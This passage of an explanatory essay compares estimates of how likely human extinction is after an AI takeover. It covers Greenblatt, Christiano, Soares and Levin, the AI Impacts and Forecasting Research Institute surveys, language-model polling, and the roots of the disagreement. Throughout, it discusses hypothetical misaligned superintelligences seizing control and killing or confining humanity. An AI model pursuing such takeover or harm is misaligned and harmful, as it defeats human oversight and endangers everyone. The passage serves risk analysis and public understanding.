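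Some readers thought an AI was much less likely to have any motive to keep humans alive. One put the chance at no more than 10% to 15%, with about 1% for concern acquired in training, 1% for acausal trade with humans elsewhere, and 5% to 10% for trade with aliens. With that range, Greenblatt's first step implies that people would be safe from industrial expansion after only 8% to 12% of takeovers. Another reader put the chance of kindness at no more than 25%, and the chance that trade would save people from death or something like it at no more than 50%.

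A different objection to the 20%, raised by a reader, is that an AI that valued the Earth slightly might give up nothing for it, because even a billionth of its future resources could be an entire galaxy that it would rather have. Similarly, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents would spend her whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. Greenblatt answered that by slight concern he means a willingness to give up that fraction, however large the amount. He added that even people who think in terms of maximising welfare would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. This is a fair defence of the 20%, but it makes the 85% harder to accept, since fewer AIs would have the kind of concern he describes.

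### Other estimates of what follows a takeover

In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano guessed that the chance of a takeover involving billions of deaths was "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". Two billion deaths would leave most people alive, so this is not an estimate of extinction. Another commenter gave a 50% chance that an AI would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone, which makes the chance of extinction after a takeover 33%. The commenter later added that mass death and extinction now seemed notably less likely.

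Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay critical of their book, summarizes their thesis as follows: AIs trained by anything like current methods will have alien preferences and, once they are more powerful than humans, will kill everyone as a side effect. The essay objects that they support this with an analogy to evolution and offer no theory that data could refute. A high probability of extinction after a takeover can be justified without such a theory, but near-certainty requires strong grounds for ruling out every kind of concern that could lead an AI to spare people.

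Soares's and Christiano's estimates differ partly because they count different outcomes as survival. Soares wrote in the same discussion that he did not claim with high confidence that humanity would be denied a small future in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer. He expected such futures to begin with something he would plainly call death, such as an AI destroying everyone's bodies and keeping records of their brains. Someone who counted people restored from those records as survivors would give a lower probability of extinction, even if they agreed with him about what the AI would do.

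*John Clark Levin's Shortform* argues that Greenblatt gives too much weight to outcomes in which about half of humanity dies. Levin notes that most airliner accidents kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes have just the right force to kill half the passengers. He thinks AI is similar because people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. He also doubts that an AI would calculate its losses as coolly as Greenblatt assumes, because current models often misbehave in irrational ways.

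Levin gives a 29% chance that a superintelligence kills everyone or keeps only a tiny fraction of people in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures do not assume a takeover. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89% of people to die on average, far more than Greenblatt does.

His two sets of figures are consistent if he considers a takeover fairly unlikely. Suppose the middle group of outcomes kills half of humanity on average, and nearly all the deaths follow takeovers. Then he expects about 33% of people to die overall, and dividing this by 89% gives a takeover probability of about 37%. Comparing his 29% directly with Greenblatt's 25% would wrongly suggest that the two men nearly agree.

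### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

The best-known survey dates from late 2023, when the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues and received 2,778 replies. One question asked how likely advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who received this wording of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

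Researchers also answered a question that assumed AI would one day outperform humans at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents then gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction. Oddly, the assumption did not change the median, which was again 5%, but the two questions also differed in wording.

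Critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Activists are therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but many of the answers came from people who had hardly considered the question.

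The Forecasting Research Institute runs a more recent panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and members of the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) describes an earlier round with 277 experts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from the round held between 19 May and 10 June 2026, in which the panel answered a question about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

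The experts answered twice, under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

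The rapid scenario nearly assumes the first factor, that somebody builds a superintelligence, but it doesn't assume a takeover. The 10% therefore combines the chance of losing control with the chance of mass death afterwards, and also includes deaths that AI causes without a takeover.

Extinction within five years would qualify as a catastrophe, so a consistent expert must give it a probability no higher than the one they give to a catastrophe. A slow decline over several generations might not qualify, and a world in which an AI altered everyone's mind but killed nobody would not.

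*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts, has figures that sound more alarming, but they cover catastrophes in general rather than extinction alone. The experts judged each of 24 risks more than 5% likely to have catastrophic results, even if people took practical steps to reduce it. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* shows that "catastrophic" included anything that killed more than a million people, as well as non-lethal disasters such as a total surveillance state.

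The choice of respondents can matter as much as the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the 2023 question to an audience at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the AI researchers' median. People who choose to attend an event about existential risk are probably more worried than most.

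Language models' estimates vary much less than people's. In November 2026 Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. In 88% of their answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its estimate, but more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest price to 13.2% at the highest.

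The models were trained on much of the same writing, so their answers are not equivalent to advice from 241 independent experts. Of their explanations, 18% referred to surveys, researchers, forecasters or similar authorities. Their agreement probably reflects what people have published about the risk more than any knowledge of how a superintelligence would behave.

None of these surveys asked separately about conversion. Some respondents may have counted it as "disempowerment" and others may not have thought of it, so the results do not measure how likely experts think conversion is.

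### Personal estimates

In September 2026, Hubinger made the unusually specific estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. This estimate is not conditional on anyone building a superintelligence or on it taking over. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he was giving his own view, not Anthropic's, and considers the risk from today's models low. He was concerned that researchers do not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and are not clearly on track to find one.

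His figure implies a chance of takeover within the decade that depends on how often extinction follows a takeover. If extinction follows only 25% of takeovers, as Greenblatt thinks, the chance of a takeover must be above 40%. If it follows 95% of them, a chance of about 11% is enough. Greenblatt counts extinctions over 300 years, so if some of those took longer than the decade, the chance of a takeover would have to be higher still than 40%.

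Most other well-known estimates are harder to interpret. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, over 95% for Yudkowsky, 46% for Christiano, 20% for the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and 10% to 20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. But it warns that such figures may refer to extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Some estimates cover outcomes that people could survive. Bengio was speaking of a future that "turns out catastrophic", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 10% to 25% for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".

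Yampolskiy's 99.9% is surprising from someone who argues that humans cannot predict what a superintelligence will do. The explanation seems to be that he is thinking mainly about control. He compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine, because developers would have to keep an extremely complex system free of dangerous faults for a century or more. If the chance of losing control were 7% a year (an invented figure), the chance of losing it at least once in a century would be

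1 − 0.93<sup>100</sup> ≈ 99.9%

Over ten years the probability would be only about 52%, so part of the gap between Yampolskiy's estimate and much lower ones may come from the different periods they cover. His argument supports a high probability of losing control, but extinction also requires that the AI then kill everyone.

### Where the disagreement lies

Long discussion has not brought the worried and the sceptical to agreement. In an older project by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 forecasters and experts tried to find out why they disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, and superforecasters had also been less worried than specialists in a larger forecasting tournament in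 2022. 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* reports that superforecasters in that tournament gave a 1% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and specialists gave 6%.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. For existential risk, they compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments, looking for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two sides settled everything else.

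About 40% of these were about cause and effect, and 26% were forecasts. Only 19% were about present facts and 11% about values. Both sides usually agree that extinction would be terrible. The method captures what guests said in interviews. Language models did most of the sorting, but two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked.

In one pair, the computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks many good AIs could limit the damage from a bad one. Yampolskiy answers that nobody gets a second chance after an existential disaster. They disagree about the second factor, whether people would lose control, and neither argument depends on what a superintelligence would want to do with humans afterwards.

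Among the other guests, the pessimists most often argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, while the optimists most often argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Both could be right, because the pessimists' argument is about what such an AI would do and the optimists' is about when anyone could build one. Some of the interviews date from 2018, and progress since then has weakened the optimists' argument much more than the pessimists'.

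Greenblatt, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Soares disagree about how likely it is that an AI would have any reason to keep humans alive after taking over. Research on how training shapes an AI's goals could reduce that disagreement, but it could not settle whether an unwanted digital copy of a person counts as a survivor, because that depends on what people mean by survival.
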